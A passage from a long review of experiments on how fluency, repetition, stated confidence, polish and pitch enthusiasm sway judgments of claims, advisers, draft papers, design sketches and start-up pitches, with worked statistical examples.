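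The difference is easiest to see for a false statement. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they answer "true" when guessing. The probability that they wrongly accept the statement is then

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a reader retrieves the relevant fact 90% of the time, and repeating a false statement raises F, the probability of relying on ease of processing, from 0.1 to 0.3. A reader who uses neither knowledge nor ease guesses evenly between true and false. If the reader consults knowledge first, the probability of accepting the falsehood rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the reader relies on ease first, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. Fluency would therefore mislead an expert reviewer much more often in the second case.

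Fazio's data seemed to favour the ease-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this. It revises the knowledge-first model, partly by allowing that people may find it harder to retrieve a fact that refutes a statement than one that confirms it. The revised model did about as well as the ease-first model on seven older data sets, and better on two new experiments designed to distinguish them.

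In one experiment, 198 people judged whether statements were true. Some were true, some were plausible falsehoods and some were obviously false. The effect of repetition on these judgments was 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the obvious ones. Knowledge reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them far better at telling true from false, but the effect of repetition was about the same as with irrelevant hints. An expert will therefore make far fewer mistakes than a novice, but familiarity may still influence the mistakes that remain.

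People can also learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. Unkelbach (2007) reports three experiments on this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. After a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false, participants judged easy statements less true than hard ones. Participants who learned this from colour contrast also applied it to statements that were easy because they had appeared before. This supports the idea that people normally trust ease because, in their experience, easy statements have usually been true.

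A later study, *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016), found that people had more trouble learning to distrust repetition than colour contrast. Learning to distrust colour contrast also did not make them distrust repetition. If that is right, an investor who has lost money on smooth pitches may learn to distrust smooth delivery but still believe a claim because she has heard it several times.

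### Judging people by how easy they are to follow

People who read a draft or listen to a pitch usually also form an opinion of its author. Oppenheimer took personal statements from applications to study English literature and replaced words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. He asked 71 Stanford undergraduates whether they would admit the applicants. The more words he had replaced, the less favourable their decisions were, whether the original essay was good or bad.

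The altered essays may have been worse because a thesaurus often supplies the wrong word. Oppenheimer therefore also replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers of the simpler version judged its author to be more intelligent. In another experiment he changed only the font, and readers thought less of the author when the font was hard to read. Writers who choose long words to impress think they are adding polish, but they make their text less fluent.

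These readers all judged finished texts, and there was no later result to compare their opinions with. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) compared students' predictions with their test results. They made two short videos in which a lecturer explained the same scientific concept in the same words. In one, the lecturer stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the lecturer slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Forty-two students each watched one video, predicted how much they would remember, and took a test a few minutes later. Those who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember about half the material, and those who saw the halting one expected about a quarter. Both groups remembered about a quarter.

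This is closer to judging partial work, because the students were predicting something that had not yet happened. They relied on a cue that seems to have had little validity. But with only about 21 students per group, the test would usually miss anything short of a large difference in learning. A lecturer who holds students' attention for a whole term may also teach them more, and a video of about a minute can't test that.

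Sound quality offers a cleaner test, since a recording can be tinny through no fault of the speaker. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people the same conference talks in high or low audio quality, then did the same with radio interviews with scientists in a second experiment. When the sound was poor, listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher. In *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?*, people found the same joke and comedian less funny with café noise in the background.

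Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) studied how people judge job applicants in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, published in PNAS. Listeners heard someone read about half a minute of an application for a senior sales manager job, then rated how likely they would be to hire the speaker. Some heard a clear recording, and others heard a version that was fully comprehensible but sounded tinny, as if through a cheap microphone. Barnstone (2025) gives the sizes of three of the effects in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*.

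| Voice | What listeners rated | Listeners | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Likelihood of hiring | 600 | 0.35 |
| Computer | Likelihood of hiring | 1,200 | 0.43 |
| Computer | Intelligence | 1,200 | 0.20 |

According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Language Log, tinny sound also reduced ratings of credibility and romantic desirability. Poor sound is arguably some evidence of carelessness, because a conscientious applicant would check the microphone first, but that is harder to argue for a voice that listeners could tell was artificial.

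Effects of this size matter most when few candidates succeed. Suppose half the applicants have clear sound and half have tinny sound, the two groups are equally good, and their ratings follow bell curves 0.43 standard deviations apart. If the employer takes the top tenth overall, about 14% of the clear-sounding applicants succeed, compared with about 6% of the others. Real interviews may differ. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist not involved in the research, pointed out to Scientific American that applicants tend to answer spontaneously instead of reading a script.

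Barnstone failed to replicate the finding. He used the original recordings, human and artificial, with 248 people (217 after exclusions) and reported no effect of sound quality on hiring. His report has not been peer reviewed, and a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.35 roughly a quarter of the time. The original experiments were much larger and deserve more weight, but an independent replication on the same scale would be useful.

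Listeners don't seem to discount poor sound as Novemsky's participants discounted the font, even though poor sound is easy to notice. In the simulated Skype interviews of *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people preferred candidates with good picture and sound even after being warned not to let quality influence them. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues drew attention to sound quality in a virtual court, but instructions given before the recordings did not remove the bias. Perhaps listeners know that the sound is poor but can't tell how much it lowers their opinion. Readers of the low-toner printout had the same difficulty and overcorrected.

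### Does difficulty make people think harder?

In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued that the effort of reading hard-to-read text prompts people to check their first answer. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the puzzles in small, pale, italic type solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for students who read them in normal type.

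*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the data from the well-known original study with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across more than 7,000 people, hard-to-read type had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The paper also found no benefit for people of higher or lower ability, or in particular formats or settings. Hard-to-read type did slow people down slightly, presumably because they took longer to make out the words.

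The pooled puzzle data do not cover every version of the claim. Song and Schwarz (2008) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and Song and Schwarz reported that a hard-to-read font made them more likely to notice. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to repeat their work. Spotting a wrong name is different from solving a puzzle, so the failure of the font effect on puzzles doesn't disprove the effect on misleading questions. But the puzzle data are a much larger body of evidence, and they give no reason to expect that a reviewer will find more errors in an ugly manuscript.

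### From a sentence to a manuscript

Almost everyone in these experiments judged something short and complete, and most of the truth experiments used trivia. Repetition has a smaller effect with more realistic material. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.41 for standard statements and 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest that readers may be more cautious about headlines, and that researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was hard to guess.

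The effects could be larger or smaller for a whole manuscript. Imagine two equally sound reports, each making 50 claims, one of them in clearer print. Suppose the clear print raises the reader's rating of each claim by 0.13 standard deviations, and the reader's overall verdict is the average of the 50 ratings. If the random errors in the ratings are independent, they largely cancel out, leaving the average with a random error of about 0.14 standard deviations. The bias doesn't cancel, because it is the same for every claim. It is therefore almost as large as the random error in the average, and the clearer report would get the better verdict about three times in four. However, people respond mainly to changes in ease, so the reader may stop noticing the print after a page or two, and then the print would have little effect on the overall verdict.

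A manuscript also gives its reader far more to judge by than a sentence about Osorno does, and some of the difficulty in reading it will come from the argument itself. An editor who gets lost in the third chapter because the author has confused two ideas has learned something about the book and would be wrong to ignore the feeling. Experimenters deliberately remove this kind of difficulty, so the editor can't use their results to decide how much weight to give it.

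Repetition may matter more for drafts than for most other things people read. A supervisor reading the fourth version of a thesis has already seen its main claims three times, so the claims may seem better supported than they did at first, even if the student has added no evidence. Judging the claims critically on first reading might help, as it did in the trivia experiments. But the protection in those experiments seems to have worn off after about two days, and a new draft usually takes longer than that to arrive.

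## Laboratory experiments on confident advice

A student can also make a thesis look better supported by stating its claims more firmly. Psychologists study the effect of sounding confident in experiments where participants have to estimate or predict something and an adviser offers an answer. The experimenters control both how sure the adviser sounds and whether the answer is right.

One hypothesis is that people rely on the confidence heuristic even when an adviser's record gives them no reason to. The competing **calibration hypothesis** is that confidence helps an adviser only until people can compare it with results. An adviser who was sure and wrong then loses more credibility than one who was unsure and wrong. Both hypotheses predict that people will prefer a confident adviser who has no record, but their predictions differ once a mistake comes to light.

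### Fictional advisers and mistaken witnesses

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found evidence for the confidence heuristic. They showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving a stock an 80% chance, for example, when the other gave it 65% (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, *Cheap talk and credibility*, 2013). Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In one experiment, the advisers' confidence also influenced how many correct forecasts the students thought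 each had made.

An invented example helps explain the students' preference. Two advisers each favor the correct outcome for 18 of 24 stocks, but the moderate one always states 75% confidence and the overconfident one 90%. The overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome for those 18 stocks, so a student who counts how often each adviser came closer will prefer him. But he is right only 75% of the time, not the 90% he claims. If each forecast is penalized by the square of its distance from the outcome, a method that rewards honest probabilities, his average penalty is 0.21 and the moderate adviser's is 0.19. Price and Stone acknowledged that students might have preferred the extreme forecasts because those forecasts gave a clearer signal.

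The evidence for the calibration hypothesis came from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), in which college students judged imaginary witnesses to a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible, The Psychologist reports. Although the mistake was not about the accident, the students apparently took it as a sign of how far they could trust the witness's confidence in general.

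In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Tenney and her colleagues concluded that people assume a stranger's confidence is justified until they get evidence about the stranger's calibration. Using such evidence seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

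### Estimating weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues suspected that the earlier results differed because the witnesses' errors were easy to notice, whereas checking the financial advisers took effort. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. They divided their confidence among fourteen ten-pound bands, and accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then chose one band and stated a level of confidence, and participants could revise their estimates.

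Each participant had a single fictional adviser, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight after each answer. For the last five, the advice was always right but came without a confidence level, and participants got no feedback. Every photograph had a true weight, so the experiment tested unchecked answers rather than unfinished work.

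At the end, the participants rated their adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities. Sah and colleagues averaged these into a credibility score, on which 5 is high:

| | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Adviser wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

This is what the calibration hypothesis predicts: confidence raised the credibility of advisers who were right and lowered that of advisers who were wrong.

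Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first says 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The average was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no detectable difference. Participants thought worst of the confident, inaccurate adviser, but there was no clear sign that they followed him less than the unsure, inaccurate one. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) suggests that confidence had no detectable effect because each adviser was always right or always wrong, so participants had nothing to gain from attending to confidence from one photograph to the next.

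These advisers were also very easy to catch. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time would miss five times in a row only about once in three million attempts, while one who is 30% sure would do so about 17% of the time. Price and Stone's overconfident adviser was much harder to catch. A well-calibrated adviser who said 90% every time would still be right on 18 or fewer stocks roughly 3% of the time, and only a student who kept a careful count would have become suspicious. Sah and colleagues point out that those students also made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention.

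### When feedback is missing or costs something

In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied the feedback. The 377 participants judged five photographs. One group learned after each answer how far off the adviser had been, another learned nothing, and a third could buy that information for one lottery ticket, when each photograph could earn them at most two. The figures below are for persuasiveness:

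| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance. The other two are statistically significant.

When feedback was free, the adviser who was confident and wrong again got the lowest credibility score, 2.39, compared with 2.98 for the one who was unsure and wrong. Accurate advisers scored about the same whether they had sounded confident (4.41) or unsure (4.27).

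Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they rated confident advisers as more credible than the others (3.54 compared with 3.20). Their ratings were still somewhat cautious, since participants who could see that a confident adviser was right rated him 4.41. But they were not as cautious with their estimates, which they moved 0.89 of the way towards a confident, accurate adviser's, about as far as participants who knew he was accurate (0.84).

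When participants could buy feedback, 44% did so at least once. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it, an average of 1.58 times across the group. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought it, and the group average was 0.63. Participants thus checked confident advisers less, even though they followed their advice more closely.

Participants had some reason to refuse to pay. The feedback on a photograph came after their final answer, so it could help only with later answers. Someone who presumes that an adviser who says he is 95% sure is right 95% of the time also expects to learn little from checking him, but checking is how he would test that presumption.

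Among people who bought no feedback, persuasiveness was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unsure ones. Among buyers, it was 0.67 and 0.68. The feedback may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to buy it, and those who are less impressed by confidence may also be more inclined to check.

Someone who judges partial work is usually in the position of the group without feedback, at least for the first few years. Suppose an editor relies on a scout who recommends unfinished novels and is always 90% sure, but is right only 70% of the time. If she distrusts him once five of his first 20 recommendations have failed, she has about a 75% chance of detecting his overconfidence, and only a 4% chance of wrongly distrusting a scout who is right 90% of the time. But if he recommends four novels a year and each takes two years to succeed or fail, she will need seven years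 to see all 20 results. Sah and colleagues make a similar point about political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too long-term for anyone to score.

When clients choose advisers by how confident they sound, advisers have a reason to sound more confident, as Goodhart's law suggests. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competing with other advisers made them more so.

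### Advice that states its own uncertainty

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons think it would be a mistake for an author to hide her doubts in response to these findings, because she can sound sure of herself while giving uncertain advice. She can say "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win," which describes the game, instead of "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win," which casts doubt on her.

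In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) report 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Many participants predicted the results of basketball or baseball games to be played that day, so the outcome did not yet exist, as with partial work. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception, that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser said "probably".

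Gaertig and Simmons also had people choose between two advisers. When the first adviser gave a flat prediction and the second an approximate probability, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% chose the second. These figures come from an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), which quotes the result.

This seems to conflict with the photograph experiments, in which the adviser who gave a lower number was less persuasive when there was no feedback. Perhaps people know that nobody can be certain about a baseball game, so 57% may sound like expert knowledge of the odds, whereas a stranger's weight is a settled fact, and an adviser only 30% sure of it sounds ignorant. If so, a writer may keep her credibility when she says that half of all first novels lose money, but may damage it when she says she is only half sure her plot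 makes sense.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report results that fit this explanation. Reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. But in one of Price and Stone's experiments, students who enjoy thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. The two studies' measures of thinking may not capture the same trait, and it is too early to assume that thoughtful judges are not swayed by confidence.

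Rating an adviser well is also different from taking the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons asked 17,615 people in 12 studies to predict a number, then showed them someone else's best guess, either alone or with a range around it. In all but one study, people relied on the guess slightly more when it came with a range, although the difference was often too small to rule out chance. Most of these guesses came from statistical models, and only two studies attributed them to a person:

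- In one, people estimated how many of 100 survey respondents preferred, say, politics to sports. They chose the adviser's guess over their own 35% of the time when it came alone and 41% of the time when it came with a range. It made no difference whether the adviser was 75% or 95% sure of the range.
- In the other, people predicted the number of hits in baseball games, and the range raised the figure from 31% to 35%. But the adviser's guesses were random numbers, and the participants' own predictions were more accurate.

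Giving a range can therefore make worthless advice more persuasive. An author who adds error bars to a sales forecast may look more careful even if she has no basis for them.

### Correcting for an adviser's known bias

A judge who knows that an adviser is overconfident could subtract the excess from his stated confidence instead of ignoring him. Stanciu and Fiser describe two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had been sure of 100% and Emma had expected 60%. If Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation and Emma says 70%, their chances are probably closer to 60% and 80%, so it makes sense to ask Emma.

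To test whether people make this correction, Stanciu and Fiser had 60 participants watch two fictional players for 120 rounds. In each round, the players said which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien and how sure they were, and the participants then saw the correct answer. Afterwards, the participants placed 60 bets on rounds in which the players disagreed, seeing only the players' answers and confidence, not the pictures.

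In the main comparisons, the players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was consistently underconfident or overconfident. Participants slightly favoured the calibrated player over the underconfident one, even when the two sounded equally sure. If they had corrected for underconfidence, they should have sided with the underconfident player even when that player sounded up to 15 points less sure. When the other player was overconfident, the average participant made no correction, although individuals varied a great deal.

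The participants had understood the task. When both players were equally confident but one was right more often, participants gave the more accurate player an advantage of about 15 points, which was roughly correct. They could adjust for how often a player was right but not for how much a player exaggerated. People may therefore punish an overconfident witness, as Tenney and her colleagues found, without being able to judge how likely the witness is to be right the next time they claim to be certain.

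The participants' own confidence closely followed that of the player they sided with, and the other player's confidence had almost no influence. If editors behave the same way, one who sides with an enthusiastic reader's report will end up about as sure as that reader, however firmly a second reader disagrees. The experiment was small, with about 25 people in each main comparison, and the players marked their confidence on a scale labelled with words instead of numbers. The players also had no motive to exaggerate, and people may be more careful with someone who is selling something.

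### When confidence is worth using

Confidence and accuracy often go together, except in experiments that deliberately separate them. Sah and colleagues note that the two were often correlated in earlier studies where advisers expressed their natural confidence, so people who followed the more confident adviser may have been behaving sensibly. Stanciu and Fiser cite 2010 work by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people made joint decisions about what they had seen. Partners who talked freely gave more weight to whichever of them was more confident, and generally did better together than either did alone.

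Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police run an identification procedure properly, eyewitnesses who are highly confident in their first identification of a suspect are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence are prone to error. Confidence at trial is a much poorer guide because, as Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* explains, repeated identifications and other influences may have inflated it by then. Even under good conditions, some confident witnesses are wrong, so *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) advises against convicting anyone on eyewitness testimony alone. Authors may similarly become surer of a project after months of defending it. If so, it would be better to ask for their first private estimate.

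Ignoring confidence that does track accuracy has a cost. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a prototype will work, one of them sure and the other unsure. Advisers of this kind are right 80% of the time when they are sure and 60% of the time when they are not, and their errors are independent. The probability that the sure one is right is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

When a sure adviser and an unsure one disagree, a judge who ignores confidence and knows nothing else about them can only guess, and will be right 50% of the time. If sure and unsure advisers are both right 60% of the time, following the sure one is no better than guessing. If sure advisers are right only 50% of the time and unsure ones still 60%, a judge who follows the sure adviser will be right in 40% of these disagreements and would do better to follow the unsure one.

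## Drafts, prototypes and start-up pitches judged before the outcome is known

A research paper or a start-up can take years to prove good or bad. Most experimenters who study early judgments do not wait that long, and measure only how much a change in polish affects people's opinions. A few researchers have instead collected old judgments and checked how the work turned out.

### The same papers before and after editing

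Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of them native English speakers. The students had worked on each paper for about eight months, and no journal had yet accepted any of them. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper. One improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other polished the words and sentences. The students checked that the meaning had not changed.

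Thirty economists each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one. No economist saw both versions of a paper or knew that some papers had been edited, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. A separate group of 18 writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written than the originals.

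| What the economists judged | Average for original papers | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | | +0.20 standard deviations |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | 33.1% | +4.1 percentage points |
| Chance of rejecting it without sending it to referees | 47.7% | −5.1 percentage points |
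| Quality of the writing | | +0.20 standard deviations |

The first three effects are statistically significant at the 5% level, but even these are imprecise. For example, the true effect on conference acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. An effect of 0.20 means a random edited paper would get a better rating than a random unedited one about 56 times in 100.

The economists' opinion of the writing rose only a third as much as the writing experts' did, and no more than the economists' opinion of the paper as a whole. Perhaps the economists found the edited papers easier to read and attributed some of that ease to better economics. That would fit the usual account of fluency, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it.

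The editors did more than make the papers easier to read. Feld and colleagues print parts of the editors' guideline in the working-paper version. The editors were to make sure the abstract stated the question, the method and the main findings, and to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue". The edited papers may therefore have been more fluent, polished and confident, and the results don't show which change impressed the economists.

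Editing raised the likelihood of conference acceptance by 11.1 percentage points for the worse-written half of the papers and by 5.8 points for the better-written half, but the difference between the halves could easily be due to chance.

Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, and it had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong altered the readability of the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the versions that were easier to read. The newer experiment deserves more weight because it is larger and used whole papers and professional editors. Two of its three authors work for the company that did the editing, but they registered the design in advance and published their data.

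### Whether clear writing is itself quality

It is debatable whether the economists made a mistake. Feld and colleagues argue that clear writing is an important part of a paper's quality because it helps other scientists, policy makers and the public understand the ideas. The edited paper may be the better choice for a conference organiser, who wants talks that people can follow. But six hours of editing the prose does not make a paper better evidence about whether a tax reduced smoking.

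Someone judging a draft should also ask how easily its faults can be fixed. If six hours of editing can fix the prose, bad prose should count for little in a forecast of the paper's eventual value, unless nobody will do the editing. A badly designed survey is much more serious, because the author may have to collect the data again. In their working paper, Feld and colleagues add that researchers who can't afford editing find it harder to get past the gatekeepers, and that science probably misses important ideas as a result.

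Clear prose may also help a hurried judge to be more accurate. In a 2021 study by Freeling and colleagues that Feld and colleagues cite, undergraduates who read better-written abstracts understood them better and were more confident in their understanding. An economist with four and a half minutes may likewise get further into a clear paper and notice more of its strengths and faults. Testing this would require following the 30 papers for some years to see whether opinions of the edited versions predicted the papers' outcomes better than opinions of the originals did.

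### Rough sketches and finished drawings

Designers face a similar problem when they show an early idea to customers. Some prefer a rough sketch because it signals that the design is still open and that criticism is welcome. Others worry that people who don't know the concept will misread one.

For *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses* (Macomber and Yang, 2011), an engineering student drew a cube, a curved designer chair and a Motorola phone, each in four line styles and four shaded styles. The student traced the hand drawings over a common outline to keep size and shape the same. About 100 people recruited online ranked each set of four drawings from least to most liked, which produced 584 usable responses.

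The rough sketch had the lowest average rank in all six sets, and people called it messy and rushed. But more finish did not always help. These are the results for the shaded phone, where 4 is the best possible rank:

| Drawing | Time to make | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rough sketch | 1 minute | 2.02 |
| Hand drawing in progress | 6 minutes | 2.39 |
| Finished hand drawing | 7 minutes | 3.47 |
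| Computer rendering | 2 hours | 2.11 |

People who disliked the computer renderings called them boring, bland and predictable. A designer who spent two hours rendering this phone would have done no better than with a one-minute sketch.

Macomber and Yang asked people which image they liked, not which product they would buy, and a person can dislike a drawing of a chair without thinking less of the chair. Participants also saw all four versions side by side, whereas a customer usually sees one. The student had drawn an existing chair and phone as if they were early ideas, so there was no eventual value left to predict.

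In *Connections Between the Design Tool, Design Attributes, and User Preferences*, Haeggman, Tsai and colleagues (2017) asked people online to judge product designs. Across 406 responses, people found designs made as prototypes more novel, better looking and more comfortable to use than those made as sketches or computer models. But the designs themselves differed, so the prototyped ones may have been better ideas, not just better presented.

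A more finished drawing may also make people more confident in their judgment. *Effect of visual quality and animation of concept representations on users' responses* (Buskermolen Ozcelik, Terken and colleagues, 2015) concludes that refined images can be more helpful when a designer wants definite judgments. Macomber and Yang cite a similar result, that designers were more confident about whether a design would meet its requirements when they saw a more realistic version. Neither result shows that the more confident judges were right more often.

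The little evidence on whether good drawings go with good designs is mixed. According to Macomber and Yang, Yang and Cham found in 2007 that the realism of engineers' sketches was unrelated to how well their designs turned out, but Song and Agogino had found a link between shaded or three-dimensional sketching and the outcome. Yang later found that making drawings with measurements early in a project also correlated with the outcome. A measurement may be a better cue than shading, because the designer has to decide how big the thing will be before writing one down.

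### How founders deliver a pitch

An investor watching a start-up's pitch is judging a company that barely exists. In *Persuading Investors*, published in the Journal of Finance, Hu and Ma (2025) studied such pitches and then looked up how the companies had done. The full draft on Ma's website covers 1,139 videos that founders made when applying to five American accelerators, which are investment programmes for very young companies. Y Combinator received the most videos, and the median length was 68 seconds. Each accelerator invested a fixed sum, so it decided only whether to invest, and 97 of the applicants (8.5%) were accepted.

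Hu and Ma measured delivery with software, in four steps.

1. For the face, one program examined ten images per second and estimated how likely each face was to be showing happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust.
2. For the voice, other programs estimated how excited and how positive it sounded.
3. For the words, a program transcribed the speech, and Hu and Ma counted words that dictionaries class as positive or negative, or as conveying warmth or ability.
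4. They averaged each measure over the whole video and combined the averages into a single score, the Pitch Factor, choosing the weights so that the score captured as much as possible of the variation between pitches.

The researchers interpret a high score as passion, warmth and enthusiasm, but it mostly reflects tone of voice. The loadings, which show how closely each measure follows the combined score, are 0.91 for an excited voice and 0.88 for a positive one, but only 0.08 for happy faces and 0.06 for warm words. When online raters chose the more positive of two videos, their choice matched the software's 89.5% of the time, so people do seem to hear what the software measures.

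Enthusiasm is a feature of delivery, like fluency, confidence and polish, and it may influence an investor in much the same way. It is still distinct from them, since a founder can be thrilled about her company and stumble over her sentences. Hu and Ma suggest that later researchers should measure fluency of speech too.

Founders who scored one standard deviation higher on enthusiasm were 3 percentage points more likely to get funding, an increase of about a third. Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most enthusiastic fifth and 6.1% of the least enthusiastic fifth. Founders who talked more about ability and competitiveness did worse, which surprised Hu and Ma because investors are supposed to look for able people.

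Hu and Ma did not assign founders to pitch enthusiastically, so better founders may have given livelier pitches. When they controlled for education, work experience and similar differences, the effect fell only slightly, to 2.6 points. They estimate that unmeasured differences would have to matter about six times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect, or 1.7 times as much on the most pessimistic assumption they tried. This is fairly reassuring, although a founder's grasp of the business, which no database records, could matter much more than a measured difference such as a master's degree.

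Delivery also seemed to matter more when women pitched. When Hu and Ma analyzed all-male and all-female teams separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in enthusiasm was associated with 1.8 points more funding for the men and 17 points more for the women. When they analyzed both kinds of team together, the figure for women was only 7.7 points, with weak evidence that it differed from the men's. In mixed teams, the women's delivery had no detectable effect, but the sample was too small to show whether the men's delivery mattered more.

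### How the funded companies did later

Hu and Ma then checked how companies that had received money from an early investor by 2017 were doing in July 2019. Companies with more enthusiastic pitches had done worse.

| Outcome | Companies | Difference per standard deviation of enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 150 | about 15% fewer |
| Raised more venture capital | 132 | 8.9 percentage points less likely |
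| Website still working | 174 | 4.3 percentage points less likely |

They could not properly examine the rare spectacular successes that investors hope for, because few of the companies had been sold or gone public by then. When they looked at the top tenth by funding or employment, they found either a similar negative relation or no clear one.

Selection alone could produce the pattern in this table, even if enthusiasm does no harm to a company and enthusiastic founders have companies as good as anyone else's. Suppose that quality follows the same bell curve among enthusiastic applicants and those with a flat delivery, and that investors judge quality perfectly but set a lower bar for enthusiastic applicants, funding the best 12% of them and the best 6% of the flat ones. The funded enthusiastic applicants will then average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean applicant, and the funded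 flat ones 1.99, because they had to clear a higher bar.

Enthusiasm could still be a good sign among applicants. If enthusiastic applicants were 0.2 standard deviations better on average and investors funded the same share of each group as before, the funded enthusiasts would average 1.87, still below the 1.99 average for the other funded applicants. A cue can therefore correlate positively with quality among applicants but negatively among funded companies, and investors deciding whom to fund need to know the correlation among applicants.

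Hu and Ma also prefer the explanation that investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. They think investors give these founders too much benefit of the doubt, and that the error shows in the companies' later performance. They do not claim that enthusiasm causes failure.

That inference requires an assumption about how quality varies. Suppose unbiased investors apply the same bar to everyone, and again 12% of enthusiastic applicants and 6% of flat ones clear it. The funded flat companies will still be better on average if quality varies about 15% more among flat applicants than among enthusiastic ones, because a larger share of those that clear the bar will clear it by a wide margin. Hu and Ma acknowledge in a footnote that their interpretation depends on such assumptions.

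Another difficulty is that at least 77 of the 174 funded companies in the survival comparison must have got their money from other investors, since the accelerators chose only 97. Those investors may never have seen the video. The explanation works for these companies only if their founders were just as enthusiastic in other meetings and the other investors were just as susceptible to enthusiasm.

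Hu and Ma did rule out one simpler kind of selection bias. Founders sometimes delete their videos, which would distort the results if, for example, unfunded founders with lively pitches did so most often. Of 527 recent videos, 126 had disappeared by March 2020, but whether a video disappeared was unrelated to how enthusiastic the founders were or whether they got funding.

### Mistaken beliefs or taste

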